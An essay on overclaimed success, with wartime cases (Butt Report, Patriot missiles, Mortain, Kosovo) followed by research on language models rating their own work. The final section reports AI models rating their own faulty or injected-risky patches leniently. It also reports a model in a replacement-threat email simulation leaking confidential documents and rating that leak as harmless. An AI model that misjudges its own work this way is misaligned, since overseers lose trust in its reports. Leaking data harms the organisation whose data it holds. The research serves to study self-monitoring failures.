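Overy adds that the cameras were new and awkward. Bomber Command had 13 suitable ones in December 1940 and 75 by March 1941. Anxious crewmen had to work the flare and shutter by hand at the most dangerous point of the flight, so some photographs did not show where the bombs burst. Butt had acknowledged that nearly half of his photographs were taken at other moments in the flight, but he used them because he could still compare the ground they showed with the navigator's calculated position.

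The best reason to believe Butt is that people inside the air force reached similar conclusions. The Air Ministry's own investigations in April and June 1941 had already found large errors. In October, a new research section within Bomber Command surveyed the three months since July and found that only 15% of bombs fell within five miles of the target, which Overy considers even worse than what Butt found. Assessors inside the organisation could evidently reach an unflattering conclusion once they stopped relying on crews' reports. Butt's position outside it may have had more effect on who heard the result than on the result itself. Churchill read his report and told Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, that it required his "most urgent attention".

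Portal thought the figures might be very inaccurate, but he agreed that navigation was perhaps the greatest operational problem facing the RAF. Until then, much of the discussion had been about whether bombs landed 300, 600 or 1,000 yards from the crew's aiming point, but those distances hardly matter if the crew is aiming at the wrong town. The Air Staff also lowered its estimate of the share of aircraft sent out that would attack the target, from two-thirds in the railway plan to a quarter in a September 1941 plan for bombing 43 German towns.

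Many accounts, including War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, credit the Butt Report with the RAF's change from bombing particular factories and railways to bombing whole cities. Overy thinks this exaggerates the report's influence. In July 1941, Bomber Command had already been ordered to spend about three-quarters of each month attacking industrial and working-class districts, and those orders drew on studies of German raids on Britain. The change to bombing cities made it much easier to count a raid as a success, because a bomb that missed a railway yard by a mile could still land in the town.

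### Photographs as a better measure

Bomber Command's research section later measured raids by the share of aircraft sent out that had attacked the target area, which it estimated from photographs taken during the bombing. The section could then find out which methods worked. After the RAF introduced Gee, a radio aid to navigation, in March 1942, the share for German coastal towns rose from 33% to 44%. Oboe, which used signals from two ground stations to tell an aircraft when to release its load, did far better. The section estimated that raids led by Oboe aircraft in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by specialist target-finding crews without it. Crew reports could hardly have shown these differences, because crews had been reporting successful attacks all along.

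Better equipment did not stop crews from mistaking fires for their target. On the night of 19 May 1942, Bomber Command attacked Mannheim, and many crews came back certain they had bombed it. Some described features of the town and the river. *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of Canada's official air force history, quotes a furious letter from Harris, who concluded from the photographs and the crews' reports that almost the whole effort had gone into bombing forest fires and possibly decoy fires. A late crew saw a large fire where it expected one and added its bombs, which made the fire more convincing to the next crew.

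Harris called the habit a disease and blamed poor skill and carelessness. He wanted crews to know they would go back to Mannheim again and again until they did the job properly. A threat like this gives crews a reason to report that the job is done, and without photographs it could have made the reports less accurate.

The RAF wanted to reduce German war production, and a photograph of the right town was still only a proxy for that. Four raids on the port of Rostock in April 1942 destroyed 70% of the old town. On the last and best raid, 52 photographs showed the target area and 13 showed the Heinkel aircraft factory, the main industrial target. But the factory was back at full production within three days.

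### The Patriot's "probable kill"

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot air-defence system automatically generated signs of its own success. Iraq fired about 80 Scud missiles, modified for longer range, at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to shoot them down with the Patriot. The Army had originally developed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later upgraded it to stop Soviet missiles. The modified Scuds flew faster than those missiles and tended to break up as they fell, so the warhead came down among pieces of fuel tank and other debris.

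A Patriot's warhead explodes near its target and throws out fragments, so the missile does not need to hit the target. Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, compares the warhead to a shotgun that fires about 1,000 pellets forward. The pellets spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so a target 30 metres away is about one-ninth as likely to suffer damage as one 10 metres away. If the Patriot explodes after passing its target, the pellets travel away from the target.

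According to the Army, a Patriot had to explode within a few metres of a Scud to have a good chance of destroying the warhead. But the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* reports that the fuse could set off the explosion at up to six times that distance and the computer would still record a "probable kill". By Postol's rule, the chance of a hit at six times the distance is about one thirty-sixth as high.

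The computer could not detect a hit. It registered that the Patriot had exploded near the target's calculated position. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, adds that the target was any object the radar was tracking as a ballistic missile, which could be debris. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets.

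On the first day that Patriots operated in Israel, their crews reported hits on Iraqi warheads that flew on and exploded on the ground. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the committee that these reports showed only that the Patriots had exploded where and when they were supposed to. People watching the explosions on television also concluded that the warheads had been hit.

### From 100% to 9%

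Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* recalls that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and that President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The official rate was 100% during the war and 96% in testimony to Congress afterwards, and it kept falling as people examined the evidence. Patriots engaged about 47 Scuds, so the percentages correspond roughly to these numbers:

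| Success rate | Scuds out of 47 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47 | Official statements during the war |
| 96% | 45 | Testimony to Congress after the war |
| 80% | 38 | Later official assessment |
| 70% | 33 | Patriot project manager, February 1992 |
| 52% | 24 | Army's revised assessment, 1992 |
| 25% | 12 | Kills in which the Army had high confidence |
| 9% | 4 | Kills that independent reviewers found strongly supported |

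Part of the fall came from a stricter definition of success. The 70% included Scuds that a Patriot had supposedly knocked off course and out of the defended area, while the 25% included only destroyed warheads. The 52% is harder to interpret. The House Committee on Government Operations describes it as the share of Scuds destroyed, but also reports Army testimony that Patriots had hit, though not necessarily destroyed, 40% of the Scuds they engaged in Israel and 70% in Saudi Arabia.

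### Tracing the Army's figures to their sources

Richard Davis led the work on Army issues at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In April 1992, he told Congress that the two main documents behind the 70% figure did not support it (Davis, 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*).

One was a spreadsheet that an Army training office had compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf and offices in the United States. In several cases, Patriot operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of Scuds launched. Double counting could produce this, for example if two batteries fired at the same Scud or one battery fired at two pieces of it. In other cases, the notes of a call described a Scud as diverted, but the spreadsheet listed its warhead as destroyed. Some entries had no supporting record. The official responsible was not surprised, and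 told the auditors that he had made the spreadsheet to keep himself and his colleagues up to date and had never tried to check the data.

The other document was an Army laboratory's draft report on ground damage. It covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia, although the project manager cited it for all of them. It depended on one engineer, who worked in the country for 5 days in February 1991 and 19 in March. He always reached the sites days or weeks after impact, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris, so he relied heavily on photographs and interviews with soldiers from the Patriot units. One photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

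The draft assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead in the air unless someone found warhead damage on the ground, but some units had not looked for any. Hildreth, a defence specialist at the Congressional Research Service, found that in about a fifth of the claimed kills the warhead might have landed in open or thinly populated country, where it could have exploded unseen.

Some warheads also failed on their own. The committee noted that Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight, and that their warheads were duds or only partly burned. When a Patriot had been fired, the Army cited these same features as evidence of a kill. An eyewitness told Hildreth that some warheads contained only concrete.

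These gaps could make a weapon that never worked appear to succeed fairly often. Suppose that every Patriot misses, that a fifth of the Scud warheads are duds, and that nobody finds the damage from a fifth of the rest. Of every 100 Scuds engaged, 20 would fail to explode and another 16 would cause damage that nobody finds. An assessor who counts a kill whenever no damage is found would credit the Patriot with a 36% success rate.

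A printout of the radar data could have helped, but an operator had to press a button at the right moment to get one. The Army had such data for only about a fifth of its claimed kills, and for the rest it relied heavily on what people remembered or wrote down afterwards. As an example of how wrong memory can be, Hildreth cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Recordings from the ship proved that officers were mistaken about whether the airliner had been climbing or descending. One operator had pressed the wrong button 23 times but reported pressing the right one a few times.

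Hildreth thought the Army had tended to count a kill when its evidence was incomplete or contradictory. The Army sorted every engagement into one of three categories: the Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, the Patriot diverted the Scud, or the Patriot failed. There was no category for unknown results, and Hildreth suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown".

Nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices carried out the assessment with staff from Raytheon, which made the missile. By April 1992, the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis. People who had built and managed the system were therefore judging ambiguous evidence about it, while the belief that it had worked was helping to justify more money for missile defence. These conditions make motivated error likely, but they do not prove that anyone on the team misjudged a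 case for that reason.

The committee found no fault with the soldiers who operated the Patriots. It blamed the first false reports on the confusion of war, the computer's misleading signals and the lack of systematic searches on the ground, all of which can cause honest mistakes. It accused government and Raytheon representatives of misleading the public with definitive statements of success, but thought many of the speakers, including Bush and Schwarzkopf, probably did not know their claims were false.

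To its credit, by the time of the hearing the project office had dropped the spreadsheet, collected more records from individual units and sent a team to Israel to find out why Israeli officials had reached such different conclusions. According to Davis, Israel counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. But Jay Garner, the general who presented the new results, still told Congress that the Army knew the Patriot had been operationally successful, although it lacked scientific proof.

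### What television and undamaged streets could show

The Army's critics also had trouble with proxies. Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television recordings of the engagements and told the committee that they showed about 25 clear misses, most by hundreds of metres, and one clear hit, possibly on a piece of fuel tank.

Postol then asked how likely it would be to see only one hit in 26 attempts if Patriots had stopped 80% of the Scuds they engaged. About three Patriots were fired at each Scud. For at least one of the three to hit 80% of the time, each must have a hit probability of 1 − 0.2^(1/3), or about 0.42. The chance of only one hit is then 26 × 0.42 × 0.58^25, and Postol put the odds against it at more than 60,000 to 1. For a success rate of 40%, he put them at about 17 to 1. The calculation assumes that the recordings are a random sample and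 that a viewer can tell a hit from a miss.

Two other witnesses disputed the second assumption. Peter Zimmerman, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, pointed out that a television camera recorded only 30 frames a second. By their estimate, a Scud travelled 35 metres between frames. Zimmerman argued that the recordings would therefore always show the Patriot exploding behind the Scud, even when it had exploded in the right place.

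That delay could explain an apparent miss of tens of metres, but it is too short to explain one of several hundred. GAO also consulted specialists in optics and missile testing for *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). They said that nobody could measure the distance between two objects in the night sky from a single camera, because the picture has no depth. They also disputed Postol's estimate that the fireball of an exploding Patriot looked more than 100 metres across, since a photograph from a daytime test showed a burst of about 10 metres. Some of the tapes might also have combined footage of different engagements. GAO concluded that the recordings could not show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit or missed. It did not analyse the recordings itself, but it discussed its findings with Postol and reported that he generally agreed with them.

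Zraket thought damage on the ground was better evidence. A Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of high explosive, enough to demolish almost any house, and such destruction in a populated area would be unmistakable. If investigators found where a warhead had landed and saw no such destruction, it had not exploded on impact. He added that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in inhabited parts of each country without causing catastrophe, so something must have prevented it.

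His argument is strongest in cities, where somebody would have noticed a large explosion, and much weaker in the desert. Hildreth accepted that the Army's assumption might be reasonable in cities. But even there, an intact street shows only that a warhead failed to explode. To credit the Patriot, an assessor would also need to know how often Scud warheads failed when no Patriot had engaged them. Hildreth recommended looking for that rate in records of the Iran-Iraq War and in Iraq's missile tests.

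GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992), a separate report from Davis's testimony, examined the 25% of engagements in which the Army had high confidence. For about 9% of all engagements, it found strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes, or radar data showing the Scud slowing sharply amid debris after the explosion. For the other 16%, it found only weaker evidence, such as computer records that a Patriot had come close, or reports of no damage on the ground.

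The 9% is therefore the share of engagements with good evidence of a kill, and the true success rate could be higher. A Patriot might have destroyed a warhead over the sea or the desert and left nothing to find. GAO concluded that the data were not sufficient to determine how well the Patriot had performed. Portable data recorders were available during the war, but American commanders chose not to attach them because they feared a recorder might unexpectedly shut the system down.

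## Checking claims against wreckage: Mortain and Kosovo

A wrecked tank is much easier to check than a missile warhead that may have fallen in the desert. It weighs tens of tons, it usually stays where it stopped, and the holes in its armour can show what hit it. An assessor who reaches it in time can collect new evidence and no longer has to rely on what the attackers saw. (For software, a withheld test does a similar job by inspecting the program itself.)

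In Normandy in 1944, a few uniformed scientists from the British army's No. 2 Operational Research Section drove to battlefields by jeep to find out what bombs, rockets and shells had actually done. The Operational Research Group's *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946) collects their reports, several of which concern vehicles that pilots claimed to have destroyed.

### Forty-three tanks at Mortain

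On 7 August 1944, German armoured divisions attacked American troops around the town of Mortain. They aimed to reach the sea at Avranches and cut off the American forces advancing to the south. Mist hid them until about midday. Then British Typhoons, fighter-bombers that could each carry eight rockets, attacked in relays for about eight hours. The pilots claimed 84 tanks destroyed, 35 probably destroyed and 21 damaged. The German advance stopped and did not resume.

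The pilots could not check these claims. Smoke and dust covered the roads, and several pilots could claim the same tank. *Typhoons in the Battle of Mortain, August 1944* (2019), which reproduces the RAF's official account, adds that no film showed where the rockets landed, because a pilot had to pull out of his dive as soon as he fired. Pilots were also likely to call any armoured vehicle a tank.

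Between 12 and 20 August, the army section and a research team from the RAF's own 2nd Tactical Air Force, which flew the Typhoons, searched the area separately. Price, in *The rocket-firing Typhoons in Normandy*, gives the causes for the 43 German tanks that investigators found:

| Cause | Tanks |
|---|---|
| Anti-tank weapons on the ground | 19 |
| Abandoned intact or destroyed by the crew | 11 |
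| Rockets | 7 |
| Unknown | 4 |
| Bombs | 2 |

If aircraft destroyed only the nine tanks listed under rockets and bombs, the Typhoon pilots' overclaim ratio was at least 9.3. American aircraft may have hit some of those nine, since they fired about 600 rockets in the same area and the investigators could not tell whose rocket had hit a tank. If aircraft are also credited with every abandoned or unexplained tank, the ratio falls to 3.5. Even if they are credited with all 43 tanks found, the pilots claimed almost twice that number.

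To assign a cause, the army's researchers looked for holes, fire damage and craters. A hole from armour-piercing shot pointed to a gun on the ground. Rocket craters around a burnt-out vehicle pointed to a Typhoon. One Panther tank had a very loose track, but its gun worked and it still had petrol, so the researchers concluded that the crew had got out to repair the track and been surprised. They found nothing wrong with another Panther. Fire could destroy the evidence, so they recorded the cause as unknown for many burnt-out lorries.

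The rockets' accuracy gives a separate check on the pilots' claims. Price cites a study of attacks in April and May 1944, which put the chance of hitting a tank with a salvo of eight rockets at about 0.7%. The Typhoons fired 2,088 rockets on 7 August, or 261 full salvos, so they could expect about two hits. To hit 84 tanks at that rate, they would have needed about 96,000 rockets. The investigators found seven tanks destroyed by rockets. That could be because a rocket that missed one tank in a crowded column might hit another, but this effect is unlikely to account for 84.

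### The air force's objections

The army section's report started an argument with the RAF that continued long after the battle. One possible explanation for the missing tanks was that the Germans had towed them away. The researchers answered that, according to prisoners, recovery crews left burnt-out tanks behind. Those crews would also have had easier tanks to recover first, since the Typhoon pilots listed 56 as only probably destroyed or damaged.

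The researchers could also have missed some wrecks. They said they had searched the area thoroughly, and that one of them had flown over it and seen nothing new. But in the introduction to their collected reports, they admitted that searching from the air had not been a great success.

*Typhoons in the Battle of Mortain, August 1944* makes further objections. Most of the wrecks that the army section recorded lay in a small area north of the town, but aircraft may have attacked over a much larger one. American engineers were already clearing the roads. On 13 August, the RAF's researchers spent the morning and early afternoon examining 25 vehicles on one road, and the engineers had removed the vehicles by the time the researchers finished. The RAF team later heard of three German salvage depots to the east, but nearly all the vehicles had gone when it arrived.

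The delay could also have obscured why a tank was lost. The Typhoons attacked on one afternoon, and ground troops then fought over the area for four more days. If a crew fled from the rockets on 7 August and an American gun hit the empty tank on the 9th, an investigator on the 12th would probably have credited the gun.

The army section did miss vehicles elsewhere. A few weeks later, it surveyed the area near Falaise where the Allies had almost surrounded the retreating Germans. It estimated that one part contained 222 tanks and self-propelled guns (artillery mounted on tracked vehicles), but a team clearing the battlefield later counted 358. The researchers had overlooked vehicles in narrow lanes, orchards, farmyards and woods. If they had missed the same share of tanks at Mortain, the true total there would have been about 69, which is still fewer than the Typhoon pilots claimed, even before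 subtracting any that guns on the ground destroyed.

The army section was not neutral, since every tank it credited to a gun was one fewer for the air force. But the RAF's own researchers, who had no obvious reason to make their pilots look worse, examined much of the same evidence at Mortain and reached very similar conclusions, though they expressed them more cautiously.

The two teams worked together in early 1945, after a German offensive in the Ardennes region of Belgium. They searched around 30 places where pilots had claimed 66 tanks and 24 other armoured vehicles. They found 101 armoured vehicles, of which aircraft had certainly destroyed one and possibly another six. Armour-piercing shot had hit 36 of them. In several cases, pilots had bombed tanks that ground troops had already knocked out. Snow hid rocket craters and burnt ground, so the teams may have missed some successful air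 attacks. Even so, pilots had claimed at least 12 armoured vehicles for each one the teams could credit to them.

### What most of the wrecks at Falaise had in common

The Falaise survey covered the whole route of the German retreat to the River Seine. Investigators examined 385 armoured vehicles and 1,361 lorries and cars closely enough to assign causes, which Price lists:

| Cause | Armoured vehicles | Lorries and cars |
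|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 14 | 6 |
| Bombs | 4 | 52 |
| Machine guns or cannon fired from the air | 21 | 377 |
| Destroyed by the crew | 148 | 27 |
| Abandoned undamaged | 121 | 502 |
| Other causes | 77 | 397 |

Aircraft had directly destroyed about 10% of the armoured vehicles, while the vehicles' own crews had destroyed or abandoned 70%. The researchers considered the overall claims a fair guide to the real losses, but rejected the claims for armour. Typhoon pilots claimed to have destroyed 222 armoured vehicles with rockets, but the researchers credited rockets with only 10 of the 301 tanks and self-propelled guns they examined in detail. For vehicles of all kinds, the British and American air forces claimed about 6,250, and the researchers roughly estimated that air attack had directly destroyed more than 3,000.

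That difference makes sense, because a burst of machine-gun fire can set a lorry alight but does little to a tank. A pilot who saw his fire hit a lorry therefore had a better proxy for success than one who saw a rocket explode near a tank, since a near miss usually just showered the tank with mud.

In written comments on the Falaise report, the 2nd Tactical Air Force accepted that the claims were too high if "armour" meant only tanks and similar fighting vehicles, but pointed out that pilots could not easily tell these from armoured troop carriers. It also objected that the researchers had paid too little attention to demoralisation.

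### Effects that leave no wreck

A count of wrecks can make an effective air attack look like a failure. Price thinks most of the armoured vehicles abandoned at Falaise had run out of fuel, and fighter-bombers had been destroying the lorries that carried it. An investigator would find no damage on a tank that stopped because its fuel lorry was destroyed elsewhere. The researchers also blamed air attack for much of the congestion and confusion on the roads.

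Fear also led crews to abandon working tanks. After British and American aircraft attacked a German column on 29 July, the army's researchers found one Panther standing on the road in perfect condition, with its petrol and ammunition. They found only one German body in the area, and local people said it was a sniper shot after the column had passed. The researchers had no doubt that the attack had succeeded.

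At Mortain, prisoners told the RAF that tank crews were extremely frightened of rockets. The crews admitted that a direct hit was unlikely, but knew they would probably not survive one. The timing also suggests that the Typhoons helped stop the attack. They went into action shortly before 1 p.m., and a German corps reported that fighter-bombers had stalled its advance since 1 p.m. American troops were resisting strongly at the same time, so the timing alone cannot show how much the aircraft contributed.

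German reports also credit aircraft with most of the tank losses, but the investigators found that ground weapons had destroyed more than twice as many tanks as aircraft had. Price attributes this mistake partly to the confusion and smoke. He also suspects that commanders preferred to blame Allied aircraft for their defeat, because this shifted responsibility to the German air force for failing to stop them. Although the Germans had good reason to count their lost tanks correctly, they had less reason to record accurately what destroyed them.

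The pilots' exaggerated claims and the Germans' reports therefore supported each other, although both were wrong about how many tanks aircraft had destroyed. Someone with only those two sources might have taken their agreement as strong confirmation. Examining the wrecks corrected that mistake, while the prisoners and abandoned tanks were evidence of an effect that a count of wrecks would miss.

### Five counts of the damage in Kosovo

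In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of the province of Kosovo. On 10 June, as the bombing ended, the Pentagon presented a chart with figures for the equipment that air strikes had hit there. In *Disjointed War*, Nardulli, Perry and colleagues (2002) compared its figures with later counts. The chart did not specify whether the equipment was destroyed, damaged or merely attacked, but Defense Secretary William Cohen said that NATO had destroyed more than half of the artillery and more than a third of the armoured vehicles in Kosovo.

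| Source | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Draft report published by Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serb general, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared stocks, 1999 to 2000 | 9 | 20 | 15 |

Newsweek's figures came from a team that General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had sent to Kosovo in July 1999. Newsweek accused the US Air Force of suppressing the team's draft and publishing inflated numbers. In *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), the team's deputy leader replied that the team's job had been to study what bombs had done to whatever equipment remained. By July, Yugoslav troops had taken away everything they could use or repair. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports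 the Air Force, added that the Army, Navy and GAO all had access to the draft.

Differing definitions explain part of the gap between the figures. The team had found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. NATO and the Pentagon counted both kinds of vehicle together, so the comparable number of wrecks is 26, against NATO's 93 and the Pentagon's 120. This still leaves 67 of NATO's 93 without a wreck.

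### How NATO reached 93

NATO's assessors started with 1,955 reports in which aircrews claimed to have hit mobile targets. They accepted a claim only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite image, an intelligence report or a forward air controller, who directed aircraft to their targets. If a crew claimed a hit within two nautical miles of another, they recorded it as a repeated strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) reports that the assessors rejected about half of the claims. Its author, Rebecca Grant, who had worked as a consultant to the Air Force, considers the method rigorous and even conservative.

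According to The Independent, NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Its investigators found wrecks for 26, accepted another 67 on the strength of several sources, and rejected 19 as duplicates and 9 as decoys. They could not confirm the other 60. The overclaim ratio depends heavily on which of these strikes count as successes:

| Strikes counted as successes | Number | Overclaim ratio for 181 reports |
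|---|---|---|
| Those with a wreck on the ground | 26 | 7.0 |
| Those with a wreck or supporting sources | 93 | 1.9 |
| The same 93 and the 60 unconfirmed strikes | 153 | 1.2 |

Some kinds of supporting evidence were weaker than others. A forward air controller watching from another aircraft could make the same mistake as the pilot, just as a German pilot's wingman could. Cockpit video can show that a bomb hit something, but may not show whether it was a real tank. A later satellite image is more useful because it can show the vehicle after the smoke has cleared.

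Nardulli and colleagues also explain that NATO counted a "successful strike" whenever an aircraft had delivered its weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. The 67 tanks without wrecks could therefore include some that needed only a new track, and perhaps some that the bomb had barely damaged. Cohen had spoken of destroying equipment, so NATO's lower figure in September did not confirm even a reduced version of his claim.

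### Had the Yugoslavs removed the wrecks?

If NATO's count was right, the best explanation for so many hits and so few wrecks is that the Yugoslav army removed the damaged vehicles. Armies normally do this, and aircrews often reported that equipment they had hit was gone the next day. The peace terms gave the Yugoslavs eleven days to leave, and Grant reports that they brought in roughly a hundred heavy tank transporters. The investigators began work only in July, up to three months after the strikes.

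However, a tank that is gone the next day may have driven away undamaged. Nardulli and colleagues doubt that the Yugoslavs removed many wrecks during the bombing, because they had few vehicles heavy enough to do it and using those vehicles would have exposed them to attack. Nardulli and colleagues also see no good reason for the Yugoslavs to have taken that risk for tanks beyond repair. The investigators found no drag marks, and most of the wrecks they found were on or near the sides of roads, where removal should have been easiest.

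One case is particularly hard to explain by the removal of wreckage. Near the end of the war, American B-52 bombers attacked Yugoslav troops around Mount Pastrik. When a reporter later asked Clark about the results, he passed the question to a pilot, who said quite a few vehicles had been destroyed. The investigators searched the area and found no wrecked equipment, not even fragments. An army might tow away damaged tanks, but it would be unlikely to pick up all the pieces of several destroyed ones.

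Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations provide a third kind of evidence. A 1996 agreement required it to report its heavy weapons each year to neighbouring countries, which could send inspectors. It declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. If NATO had destroyed close to 93 tanks, Yugoslavia must have replaced most of them or reported false numbers. If Yugoslavia had instead repaired most of the tanks that were hit, its declarations would fit NATO's count of hits, but NATO would have destroyed very few tanks.

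The declarations are not a reliable count of losses either. They show nine fewer tanks, although investigators had found fourteen wrecks. They list only one type of self-propelled gun, and its number fell by just one, although there were twelve wrecked guns on the ground. Some of those may have been types the agreement didn't cover. The declared number of mortars rose by 21, so purchases, repairs or changes in counting could have hidden losses of other weapons too. Nardulli and colleagues warn about these problems, but conclude from all the evidence that the damage was fairly modest. They add that the departing Yugoslav units looked ready to fight and had large amounts of undamaged equipment.

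### Decoys, hidden tanks and the standard of proof

The Yugoslavs built fake tanks from black logs and old lorry wheels, and The Independent reports that these were hit far more often than real ones. They also protected an important bridge by building a copy out of plastic sheeting 300 metres away, which NATO "destroyed" many times. An inspector on the ground can recognise logs immediately, yet NATO identified only 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes. Some decoys may have stayed in the total if their wreckage had disappeared before the investigators arrived.

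Clark argued that the air strikes had succeeded in a different way, by forcing Yugoslav troops to hide their heavy weapons. This could be true even if every bomb missed, just as fear of rockets could stop a tank at Mortain, but the claim needs separate evidence. NATO wanted the bombing to stop violence against Kosovo's Albanians, but Nardulli and colleagues find that it had little direct effect on the violence. Yugoslav forces carried out mass expulsions in April, and the number of their ground troops in the province more than tripled during the war.

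The people who judged the evidence also had interests in the result. Clark commissioned the assessment of a campaign he had commanded. According to the research organisation RAND, John Corley, the Air Force general who led NATO's assessment, also directed the office that managed the Air Force's own studies of the war. RAND employed Nardulli and his colleagues, and the US Army sponsored their book. Grant explains that the services cared so much because, if aircraft had hit almost nothing, supporters of land forces could argue that defeating an army still takes soldiers on the ground.

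These interests do not show that anyone falsified a count, but they make the choice of standard important. For example, NATO could not confirm 60 of the reported tank strikes. The Independent describes them as impossible to confirm, while Air & Space Forces Magazine calls them probable hits and treats their exclusion as a sign of caution. Both descriptions refer to the same pilots' reports, and by the time investigators reached Kosovo, there was no wreckage that could show whether the tanks had been hit.

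## Why language models rate their own work too highly

Researchers can show a language model the same piece of work twice, once as something it has just done and once as something a user has brought in, and see whether its rating changes. The model can thus come close to judging its own work as if someone else had done it, which a pilot over Kosovo could not do with his own strike. As a result, the wartime records could not separate the effect of having flown the mission from the effect of having had a poor view of the result.

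Researchers who run experiments on models distinguish two biases that people often confuse. In *self-attribution bias*, a model rates the same work higher when it appears to be the model's own. In *self-preference bias*, a model scores or chooses its own output above another's of equal quality. Suppose a model gives its own patch, a small change to a program, 8 points out of 10 and gives another model's patch 6. The model may be biased, or its patch may be better. But if it gives the same patch 8 points when the patch is presented as its own and 6 when it is presented as someone else's, at least one of the ratings must be wrong.

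### The same patch in three places

A conversation with a language model consists of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. Each time the model writes, it receives the conversation so far, called its *context*. The easiest way to have an agent check its work is therefore to add a question after the work in the same conversation. This also takes little extra computation, because the computer has already processed everything before the question.

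Khullar and colleagues tested whether this arrangement distorts the answer. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate work in three formats:

- **Fresh context:** the work appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- **Same turn:** the model does the work and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the work stands in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

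In the code-correctness task, the models wrote patches for reported faults in real software and rated the patches from 0 to 10. The software's tests determined which ones worked. The researchers chose faults that a weaker model had failed to fix, so there would be enough bad patches to catch.

For the code-risk task, the researchers planted comments in the software, disguised as notes from its maintainers, with instructions to add something unsafe, such as an insecure way of running commands. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material the model is supposed to work on. The researchers kept only the patches in which a model had followed the instructions, then asked the model how risky its patch was and whether the project should accept it.

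Two other tasks involved using a computer. One had 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. In the other, a model threatened with replacement handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well ratings separate correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three correct patches are rated 9, 8 and 7, and three incorrect ones are rated 6, 3 and 2. The correct patch has the higher rating in all nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the incorrect patch rated 6 were rated 8 instead, it would tie with one correct patch and be rated above another. The correct patches would then score 7.5 out of 9, and the AUROC would fall to 0.83.

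When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. This means it ranked the wrong patch higher in about 1 out of 100 pairs in a fresh context, and in about 11 out of 100 in the same turn.

Adding two points to every rating would not change the AUROC, because the order would stay the same. The AUROC fell, so the inflation was uneven, and Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. If all ratings rose equally, a developer could compensate by requiring a higher score before accepting a patch. That works much less well when incorrect patches gain the most, because the higher threshold also rejects more of the correct ones.

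The effect on decisions could be large. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a compromised patch when the format implied it was their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Extreme changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

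The researchers varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could write out before it rated the risk of a patch. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. It did weaken the bias in some cases, possibly because the conversation then resembled the model's own output less closely.

### Why telling the model "you wrote this" changes little

Telling a model that it wrote a patch does not seem to be enough to produce the bias. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and either named the model itself as the author, named another model, or left the author out. Each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale across the three versions. The same model rated the risk much lower when the patch appeared in its own earlier turn.

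Putting a patch in the model's turn was not enough to cause the bias either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same-turn and previous-turn formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across many pairings of author and rater, ratings were most inflated when a model rated what it had actually written. In the coding tasks, then, the bias mostly required both that the model had written the patch and that the patch appeared in the model's turn. How a model recognizes this combination is still unknown.

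Other experiments have found that labels matter more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, and each model repeatedly picked the 20 it thought would work best together. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Labelling a selection as the model's own instead of another language model's raised its average score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made it. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's.

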